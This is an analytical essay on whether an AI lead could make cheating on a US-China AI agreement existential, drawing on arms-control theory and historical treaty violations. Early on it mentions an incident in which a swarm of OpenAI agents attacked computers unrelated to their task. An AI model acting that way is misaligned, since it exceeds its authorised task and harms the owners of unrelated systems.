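# Could an AI lead be so decisive that breaking an agreement threatens a rival's survival?

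## What is the worry about cheating on an AI agreement?

The United States and China run the two most advanced artificial intelligence programmes, and since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about the risks. Some researchers, company heads and legislators want an agreement that limits what either country may build, or how fast. One recurring objection is that a country might defect, which means breaking the agreement, secretly or openly, while the other still keeps it. On some views of what AI can do, a state that keeps an AI agreement while its rival cheats might lose a war or its independence, whereas a state cheated on a trade agreement loses money. A government that holds such a view has a reason to refuse an AI agreement, even if it would be glad for both sides to keep one.

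The objection moved to the centre of the American debate in September 2026, with Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had held a version of the objection himself. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. Two developments changed his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In his account, this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and he proposes three steps: outside evaluators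 working inside each frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

That last step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile forces in the 1970s. The highest is a full pause. A limited agreement restrains some AI activities and leaves the rest of the competition free, so the bioweapons ban is a very limited agreement and the full pause is hardly limited at all.

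Amodei is much more hopeful about some levels than others. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports his hope that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping might agree on the bioweapons ban, but quotes his view that a speed limit would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to move ahead. He rejects the highest level, a full pause, in the second part of his essay, published on 30 November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its judgement that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore seems to include the full pause to complete the scale, not to ask for it. The second part also proposes a domestic speed limit, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among its five principles for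 AI legislation.

The essay's account of China makes it an awkward peace offer. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). He asks Washington to keep its restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). Beijing's foreign ministry called this fearmongering. Trump also attacked the essay, describing efforts to slow AI development as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

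Defection is the case in which China signs an agreement, the United States slows down, and China carries on. According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma in his plan would come if China decided not to slow down. That is a different problem, because if China openly declines to join, it has broken no agreement, and the United States can see that it is in a race and act accordingly.

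A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express, helps to distinguish the two. It models a race between two players with four parameters: the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology (which may exceed the value of winning), and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The model produces four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both players pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause. In "Trust" both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other would exploit it. The worry about cheating applies mainly to "Trust", where an agreement would help if each side could believe the other. The newspaper reads Amodei's essay as a response to "Subversion", since he expects the laggard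 to keep going and wants export controls to prevent it from taking advantage of a pause.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The record of US-China cooperation on AI is thin compared with the ladder. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in 2024. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement restrains only the use of AI in that decision and does not cover what either country may develop.

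At their summit in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue talks, which the Trump administration calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Much of the channel's design was still undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A secret training programme that goes according to plan is neither an accident nor an attack, so a channel of this sort could work as intended without giving any warning of cheating.

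In November 2026 Trump and Xi met again, in China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this, so its content is known only from Bessent's account. The understanding is broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear use, but it is also vaguer, since an officer could approve every AI recommendation within seconds and still be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed it but warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

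The next round of the dialogue was due around the same time, at or near the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke at the summit, but VOA's account of the leaders' meeting mentions no session of the dialogue. The presidents' meeting is not evidence that the officials who were to compare incidents and safety practices also met.

None of these understandings limits AI capabilities or gives either government a way to verify what the other does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

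### Ahead, decisive, existential

"Whoever wins AI, wins", Trump said in the week of the essay. The sentence is hard to assess because it combines three claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that one country is ahead, meaning that its best models score higher than its rival's or that it has more chips to run them on. For example, Anthropic writes in a paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Being ahead may matter enormously for trade and prestige, but it isn't enough by itself to tell us who would win a war.

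The next claim is that a lead is militarily decisive, meaning that it gives one side enough superiority to impose its will in a war or by threatening one. To gain that superiority, the side with the better model has to turn it into weapons, plans, cyber operations or production, in sufficient quantity, before the other side adapts. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last, which Amodei's warning does not specify. It also asks why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should no longer matter. Bauschard's complaint that the danger is "more asserted than demonstrated" is harder to dismiss because he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

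The strongest claim is that an AI lead is militarily existential, meaning that it threatens a state's survival or independence and not only its relative power. A state can be decisively superior without posing that threat. Britain won the Falklands war of 1982 outright, but Argentina's independence was never in question. Whether a defeated state survives depends on what the winner wants and what the loser can still do to resist. The United States and China each have a second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after losing a conventional war is in a poor position, but the enemy cannot safely dictate whether it survives. So an AI lead could decide a war over Taiwan, for example, without threatening either state's survival. To threaten a nuclear power's survival, the lead would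 probably also have to weaken or get around its deterrent.

A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination, goes beyond all of these. It is easily confused with a militarily decisive lead, which may be enough to win only one war in one region, whereas nobody anywhere could resist an actor with the advantage Bostrom describes. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, moves quickly from one idea to the other. It opens with the prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and two sentences later the free world's "very survival" is at stake. The second claim does not follow from the first without further argument.

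The phrase "militarily existential" entered the public dispute over Amodei's essay through a reader's letter to *The Straits Times*. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci complains that Amodei labels China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and doubts that Beijing will negotiate when described this way. The letter is an unreliable guide to what Amodei meant, because in the sentence that The Korea Times quotes, the "grave danger" is a Chinese lead in AI, not China itself. The letter may have misapplied "militarily existential" in the same way. The difference matters for policy. Hardly any agreement with China would make sense if the country itself were the existential threat. But if the threat is a particular kind of lead, an agreement is tolerable as long as breaking it cannot produce that lead.

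### The objection in four premises

*Silly*, a post on a personal blog, gives the popular version of the worry. It calls it "national suicide" to depend on an enemy to honour an agreement not to use AI for weapons development, because the United States could not detect a violation before the results were used against it. The post offers no evidence, but the same reasoning appears in more official settings, and it rests on four premises.

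1. A lead in AI can be militarily decisive, and a large enough lead can be existential for the state that lacks it.
2. A state that cheats on an agreement can gain a lead of that size while the other side complies.
3. The complying state would find out too late to prevent this.
4. Restraint would have caused the exposure: without the agreement, the complying state would have been safer.

If all four are true, a government that puts survival first should not sign, however much it would like both sides to slow down. The objection fails as it stands if any one of them is false, though an agreement may still be a bad idea for other reasons.

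The view that a lead can be decisive has the most powerful supporters and, so far, the least argument behind it. Trump holds it, and so does Bessent, who said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express points out that, in the KU Leuven model, remarks like these amount to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for a rational agreement. The remarks are evidence of what American leaders believe rather than of what AI can do in a war, but such a belief can block an agreement whether or not it is correct.

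Whether cheating can produce such a lead depends on where the two sides start. A cheater that starts behind has to close the gap before it gains anything, and until then the complying state's lead protects it. American officials disagree with one another, and with outside analysts, about how large that lead is. NDTV reports that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap in models, while China remains behind in chip production. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks the fear that pacing would hand China the race misreads Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it was in fact behind. Recursive self-improvement could turn a small head start into a large one, which creates a difficulty for the speed limit in particular, because the activity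 most worth restraining is also the one that would most reward a cheater.

The worry is that cheating would be discovered too late, because AI development is harder to observe than nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where it is answering questions about recipes, in the New Indian Express's comparison. In Shapira's recorded interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today. Harris still expects a disaster to push the two presidents into a deal, so he sees this as a reason to prepare verification and enforcement rather than give up. Even if a country can't confirm that a rival is complying, it could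 still learn of serious cheating in time to respond, since a defector or an intercepted message may reveal a violation that no inspection regime would have caught.

Most versions of the objection leave the fourth premise unstated, and it is easy to accept by accident. To test it, we have to compare the danger under an agreement that the rival breaks with the danger under no agreement at all. Without an agreement, the rival is still developing AI, openly and probably faster, and the complying state might lose that race too, or win it with systems that it cannot control. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei here. He thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably required. He would have the United States pause first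 and then negotiate. It would resume development only if Beijing seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger from AI itself will find the fourth premise doubtful even if the other three are true. The scope of the agreement also matters, because a state that gives up one activity and keeps competing in the rest is less exposed than a state that stops altogether.

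The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. For illustration, if a government gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent (0.7 to the fourth power). Someone who makes the objection can fairly reply that no sane government accepts a one-in-four chance of national ruin for the sake of a treaty. That reply would settle the matter if declining the treaty were safe. If racing carries a comparable chance of ruin, through defeat or loss of control, the government has to compare two large risks, and it needs to know much more about each premise than it can learn from either side's slogans.

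A planner in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States, and in one respect it is stronger. If Anthropic is right about compute, the United States could break an agreement and pull ahead faster than China could, and American leaders have said in public that whoever wins AI wins everything. Chinese security officials already reason along these lines. Chen Yixin warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and its critical information infrastructure, The Korea Times reported. If an agreement protected the United States against Chinese cheating by preserving the largest possible American lead, Beijing would see it as one the United States could break at will.

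## How can one tell whether breaking an agreement would be existential?

The objection to an AI agreement depends on what a cheater could do with its gains before the other side reacts. American and Soviet negotiators spent decades on the same problem with missiles, and their work and the theory developed around it already provide most of what a test for AI needs.

Much of that theory goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. As Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they gave arms control three aims: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Rivals can pursue all three without being friends or even reducing their weapons. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes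 of War*, recalls that this sounded odd at the time because most people thought of disarmament and military policy as opposites. Schelling and Halperin thought the two should have much the same aims. They held that a government should judge a treaty, like a weapons programme, by how safe it leaves the country, including if the enemy cheats.

Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, gave the Senate a standard for deciding which violations matter. He said verification is effective if the United States would detect any "militarily significant" violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, traces the definition to the hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should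 be able to notice patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk.

Under Nitze's standard, a state can miss a good deal of cheating and still be safe. In early 1990 Washington learned that three East European countries held SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty banned, only because East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own. The three countries, which Moscow no longer controlled, had 72 of these missiles, compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. The verification system had missed the SS-23s, but they could not have changed the outcome of a war.

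Whether a violation is significant depends on how much each side has left. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, gives the example of China, which then had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons. Secretly making material for 30 more would not have overturned the balance, but in a world without nuclear weapons, a single hidden one would matter at once. The same reasoning favours limited AI agreements over a complete halt, though AI has no unit as convenient as the warhead for measuring the size of a violation.

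Nitze's threshold is also lower than the one at issue here, because a violation can be militarily significant without being existential. A treaty can therefore fail his standard without putting any party's survival at risk.

### Why a state may refuse a deal it would like

Nitze took for granted that the injured state would still be strong enough to respond. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains what happens when it might not be. He described a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to a fight but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. He illustrated this with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In ordinary repeated dealings, tit-for-tat (cooperate at first, then copy whatever the other side did last) can keep both sides honest. It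 can't help the gunslingers, because the one who trusted wrongly is dead and can't retaliate.

Fearon also worked out how large the temptation has to be. Let p_f be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if the enemy does. Let c_A and c_B be what war costs each side, as a share of what they are fighting over. No settlement can remove both sides' reasons to attack when

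p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of victory from 40 to 70 per cent, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. The 30-point advantage exceeds the combined loss of 20 points, so every peaceful settlement is unstable. Fearon doubts that real cases often go this far. He does not find European leaders reasoning that no settlement could hold even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of stable settlements than eliminates it.

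An AI agreement is closer to another of his cases, in which states bargain over a source of military power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and they would then have been too weak to enforce the deal. After they refused, the Soviet Union attacked, and Finland kept its independence but lost more land than Stalin had first asked for.

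Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds one mechanism behind all of these cases: bargains break down when power shifts too far, too fast. In his simplest version, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and one side's chance of victory is about to rise by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the side in decline prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to undermine a bargain. If war would destroy half, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough. Nuclear weapons therefore protect bargains between the states that own them by making d, the share of the stakes that war would destroy, very large. An AI capability that shielded its owner from retaliation would weaken that protection by both lowering d and raising Δ, the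 shift in the chance of victory.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. When small concessions produce only small changes in power, the states in the model never fight, because the rising side can always keep its demands small enough that the other would rather concede than fight. A bargain can fail when power jumps, as it might when one side gains a mountain pass. Negotiators would find an AI lead that grows a little each quarter much easier to accept than one that suddenly cancels a rival's deterrent.

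*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before either state develops it. If that is right, declining to sign an agreement is dangerous too. In Fearon's and Powell's models, however, both sides can see the shift in power coming, whereas a state that cheats hides it. Fearon and Powell explain why a government might refuse an agreement at the outset, and Nitze's standard covers the cheating it cannot see, so a test for AI agreements has to include both.

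### Five conditions

Breaking an agreement is existential for the state that keeps it only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The gain defeats the forces that the victim relies on for its survival, including its means of retaliation.
2. The cheater can use the gain before the victim detects the cheating and responds.
3. The victim cannot adapt in time.
4. The cheater is confident that the advantage will work.
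5. The victim would have been safer without the agreement.

The advantage a cheater needs to defeat a victim's forces depends on the victim. A state with no nuclear weapons and no allies may have only its army, and a cheater that can beat the army can end its independence. Against a nuclear power, the cheater needs a much larger advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series by Pimpale that tries to make Bostrom's concept testable, lists the conditions for retaliation. Leaders must be able and willing to order it, the weapons must survive the first strike, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way that matters to it. A decisive advantage has to remove at least one of these conditions.

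The timing condition is an inequality:

**development time + conversion time < detection delay + response time**

Development time runs from the start of cheating until the cheater has the forbidden AI system. Conversion time is how long the cheater then needs to turn that system into fielded military capability. Together they make up the response window, the period in which a response can still prevent a decisive advantage. Detection delay runs from the start of cheating until the victim has convincing evidence, and response time runs from then until the victim's countermeasures take effect. Nitze's standard is met if, for every militarily significant violation, detection delay plus response time is no longer than the response window.

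Suppose, hypothetically, that a cheater needs nine months for development and fifteen for conversion, while the victim needs six months to detect the cheating and twelve to respond. That makes 24 months for the cheater and 18 for the victim, so the victim is safe with six months to spare. If automated research then cuts development to two months, the cheater needs only 17 months, one less than the victim, and the agreement has become dangerous even though its text and inspectors are unchanged. Adding development and conversion times can also overstate the victim's safety, because a cheater that starts converting early versions of a system while developing later ones needs less than the total.

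Detection delay is longer than it may seem, because the evidence must convince a government, not only an analyst. In 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on testing, recalls that President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. The next president withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and a proper allowance for its geology. A government can lose time if it doubts evidence of a real violation, but believing a mistaken charge can wreck a working agreement.

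Secrecy also limits how a cheater can use its advantage. A breakout is a rapid move from real or apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. Krass, writing on verification in the Cold War, notes that a breakout based on secret violations must stay secret until the cheater uses the new capability. But it is hard to threaten a rival with a weapon that must stay hidden. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that stop working once the enemy knows about them. A cheater whose AI advantage is of the second kind cannot use it to coerce anyone, so it must either attack or keep the advantage secret.

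Unlike response, adaptation does not require a state to know that its rival is cheating. A state that disperses its forces, repairs its networks or continues permitted work on defensive AI may make a rival's secret gain useless. How much it can adapt depends partly on the agreement. An agreement that also stopped defensive work would remove a protection that does not rely on inspectors.

Confidence matters because an attack that fails may bring the retaliation it was supposed to prevent, and a cheater would have to trust a capability it has never used against a real opponent. Doubt about whether the attack would work is probably the weakest of the five protections. Fearon recounts that in February 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked immediately, and the imperial council chose war. Leaders who expect their position to get worse may accept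 odds that would normally deter them. They can also misjudge those odds, and a victim that survives a misjudged attack may still lose cities.

Comparing the outcomes with and without an agreement separates the danger of the agreement from the danger of a rival's lead. If China would reach a decisive capability in the same year either way, and nothing the United States gave up would have stopped it, the lead would be existential but the agreement would have added nothing to the danger. An agreement adds danger only by leading the victim to give up work, or to neglect precautions because it believes it is safe. It can also reduce the danger by constraining the rival. A programme that has to be hidden will usually be smaller and slower than an open one, and the rival may not cheat at all.

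The comparison therefore has to cover the whole agreement, not only its worst outcome. Suppose a government puts its chance of losing its independence at 10 per cent in an open race, 15 per cent if it signs and the rival cheats, and 2 per cent if it signs and the rival complies. If it thinks the rival has a 40 per cent chance of cheating, its total risk under the agreement is 7.2 per cent (0.4 × 15 plus 0.6 × 2). Signing is then safer than racing, even though being cheated is worse than racing. Racing would be safer if cheating were sufficiently more likely or more dangerous.

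### Four agreements under the test

In a study of past non-compliance, the National Institute for Public Policy (2018) cautions that cases of cheating differ in who cheats, why, how openly and with what effect on security. Four cases therefore cannot show how often defection is existential, but they can show which conditions tend to fail.

| Condition | German rearmament | Soviet biological weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | Iran under the 2015 deal |
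|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain defeats the victim's forces | Yes, for France in 1940 | No | No | No for the United States, doubtful for Israel |
| Usable before detection and response | Before an effective response, but not before detection | Yes | No | No, at declared sites |
| Victim cannot adapt in time | No | In part | No | No |
| Cheater is confident | Hitler was, several of his generals were not | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
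| Victim safer without the agreement | Doubtful | No | No | No |

The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, allowed Germany an army of 100,000 men and no tanks, military aircraft or submarines. Germany began cheating early, and from the mid-1920s it trained pilots, and later tank crews, at secret sites in the Soviet Union. The Allied inspectors left in 1927. The secret work produced experts and prototypes, but not an army that could defeat France. Germany built that army after March 1935, when Hitler publicly announced an air force and conscription. He sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later, and Germany defeated France in June 1940.

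This is the only one of the four cases in which a victim lost its independence, and detection had almost nothing to do with that loss. Britain and France had five years to respond after Hitler's announcement, but they spent some of that time accommodating him. In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own. Britain and France were uncertain about his aims. After the annexation of Austria in 1938, Powell notes, the senior official at the British Foreign Office thought that Germany might be starting to expand eastwards, but warned against rushing to conclusions. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples, to which Versailles can be added.

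It is also hard to show that France would have been safer without the treaty, which did not limit the French army and delayed German rearmament. The treaty arguably fed the resentment that brought Hitler to power, but that resentment came from its terms, not from France keeping an agreement while Germany broke it. Rearmament in the 1930s took years and required conscripts and factories. With AI, a victim might have much less time and no evidence as obvious. Governments may well fail to act on five months of ambiguous evidence, given that they wasted five years of open warning in the 1930s.

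The Soviet biological weapons programme is closer to what people fear from AI, because it stayed hidden. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. By then the Soviet Union had started a new secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence reached the West only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

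Counting from 1975, the detection delay was about four years for a strong clue and fourteen for a convincing witness. The Soviet Union had usable weapons well before then, so the timing inequality held, and American doctors could not prepare for agents they knew nothing about. But American survival did not depend on detecting the programme, because anthrax cannot sink a missile submarine, and a Soviet leader who used it on a large scale would have had to expect a nuclear reply. The United States had also given up little under the convention, since President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before it existed. A hidden AI lead would be more worrying than a hidden stockpile because it might help its owner against the nuclear deterrent itself and might speed up its own growth.

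The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles so that each side could still retaliate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration negotiated it for several purposes, including stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. Factories can produce small interceptor missiles fairly quickly, but the large radars that a nationwide defence needs take years to build and are visible to satellites. The negotiators therefore limited the radars. Each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be little use for defending the interior.

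In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American intelligence spotted it in 1983. The Soviets claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but they admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down before it worked. Their claim fits the finding of a 1985 study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that verification deters militarily significant secret violations but not the stretching of ambiguous terms.

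Americans disagreed about how much the radar mattered. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* counted missile-tracking radars among the militarily significant Soviet violations. Hafemeister calls Krasnoyarsk a clear breach that would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge the radar by itself, in which case it matters little, or as the first piece of a nationwide defence, in which case it would matter more. But that defence would also have needed many more interceptors, and the United States found the radar, the slowest part to build, before it was finished, so the treaty's design worked even though the Soviet Union did not comply.

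AI also has parts that are large, visible and slow to build, such as data centres. The outside of a data centre does not reveal its purpose the way the radar's position and direction did, so an AI treaty that took the same approach would probably have to limit the size of the building or what goes into it.

Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around "breakout time", defined narrowly as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials put it at two to three months. The deal cut the number of installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and limited the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. These limits raised the estimate to about a year. International inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant and would probably have noticed a breakout there within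 weeks, leaving most of the year to respond.

In the terms of the inequality, that year was only development time. Iran would still have had to build a working weapon and a means of delivering it, so the real response window was longer. But the estimate covered only plants inspectors knew about. Ifft notes that a dissident group, not an inspector, had revealed Iran's earlier undeclared enrichment. At a secret plant, the detection delay might have lasted the whole year.

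One Iranian bomb could not have threatened the survival of the United States. Israeli leaders called it an existential threat to their country, though Israel is widely thought to have its own nuclear deterrent. The years after the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 show what could happen without an agreement. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2024 American officials estimated that it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in a week or two.

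Both sides could check the estimate of Iran's breakout time because it was calculated from the number of centrifuges, their known output, and a known starting stock of uranium. Nobody has such a formula for AI. Counting chips is not enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If AI systems are doing the research, the breakout time could also shrink while both sides still keep the agreement.

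## How could a lead in AI become military superiority, and how fast?

A better AI model strengthens an army only after several further steps. The model has to speed up research, the research has to produce a new weapon or a better use of an old one, factories have to build the weapon, soldiers have to learn to fight with it, and commanders have to use it before the enemy finds a way to counter it. Most of the disagreement is about how long these steps take and whether a rival that starts six months behind will stay that far behind.

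### From a model to a fielded force

A lead in AI could quickly become military superiority if AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that advanced models will shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a widening lead in every technology that matters for national security. Anthropic sells such models and wants Washington to protect its lead, so it has an interest in the prediction being believed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues give a reason for doubt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy, and they think the narrow ones could advance rapidly without the broad ones. A system that is very good at making the next model cheaper to train may therefore still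 be mediocre at designing a torpedo.

Weapon designs can change very quickly during a war. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) writes that product cycles for Ukrainian drones last only weeks because manufacturers work directly with units at the front. But those are improvements to an existing weapon, and entirely new weapons take longer, even with ample funding. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and took three years to produce a usable atomic bomb. Better AI models might speed up the thinking, but engineers would still have to build prototypes and find out why they fail.

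The quality of a country's AI models matters least at the production step. According to Ferguson, Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers expect to make 8 to 15 million, probably including civilian ones. The United States has the best models, but its defence department's "drone dominance" plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, about 3 per cent of Ukraine's expected output for 2026.

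Bauschard makes the same point against Amodei, who thinks a Chinese lead could let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones". The leading country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and move the drones to the war. Some people expect AI to remove this obstacle by automating industry and multiplying what factories can make. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the military effects that believers in AI dominance foresee. But the first automated factories would have to be built with today's industrial base, and China's is the stronger of the two.

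Anthropic's boldest claim is that when a new model gets better at targeting or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software that runs on weapons an army already owns. Anthropic says that the Chinese military procures DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and an army that already uses models this way could install a better one much as a company does.

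Such speed is far less plausible for new hardware. The US Navy's first carrier-based drone won approval for low-rate production only in May 2026, Ferguson notes, and the F-35 fighter took almost fourteen years to go from its 2001 contract to its first combat-ready squadron. Ferguson also thinks China badly lacks combat data for training military AI, largely because it has not fought a war since 1979.

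The last step is the hardest to speed up because it depends partly on what the enemy does. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that competent enemies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended both on a deception and on French and British generals being slow to see through it. A superhuman planner might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

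In Ukraine, both armies countered drones with jamming and plain netting. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so the attacker would have to keep replacing its losses, and its pace would again depend on how fast factories could build replacements. Even a monopoly that lasts for years may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe in those years.

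### The arithmetic of leads

If two countries both turn AI models into fielded forces faster, the danger comes sooner but the leader's head start stays the same. As a made-up example, suppose that country A has a certain model in January 2027 and country B matches it in July. If both need five years to turn the model into fielded forces, A is ready in January 2032 and B in July 2032. If both need only two years, A is ready in January 2029 and B in July 2029. A is six months ahead in both cases.

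More generally,

**military lead = model lead + (rival's conversion time − leader's conversion time)**

If A takes 18 months to turn its AI models into military capability and B takes 30, A's six-month lead grows to 18 months. If A takes 24 months and B takes 18, they field the new capability at the same time, even though B's models were worse throughout. Given the drone figures, Americans should find the second case more worrying. Anthropic similarly concedes that China could make up for weaker models by working AI into its economy and security services more quickly.

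If a country that broke the agreement could turn its AI lead into military superiority in two years instead of five, its rival would have three fewer years to respond, even if the cheater ended up no further ahead.

A lead of the same number of months can also become a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a six-month lead equals seven points. If progress became three times as fast, it would equal 21 points, roughly the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5. A follower that stayed six months behind would then face a far more capable opponent.

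### How large is the lead?

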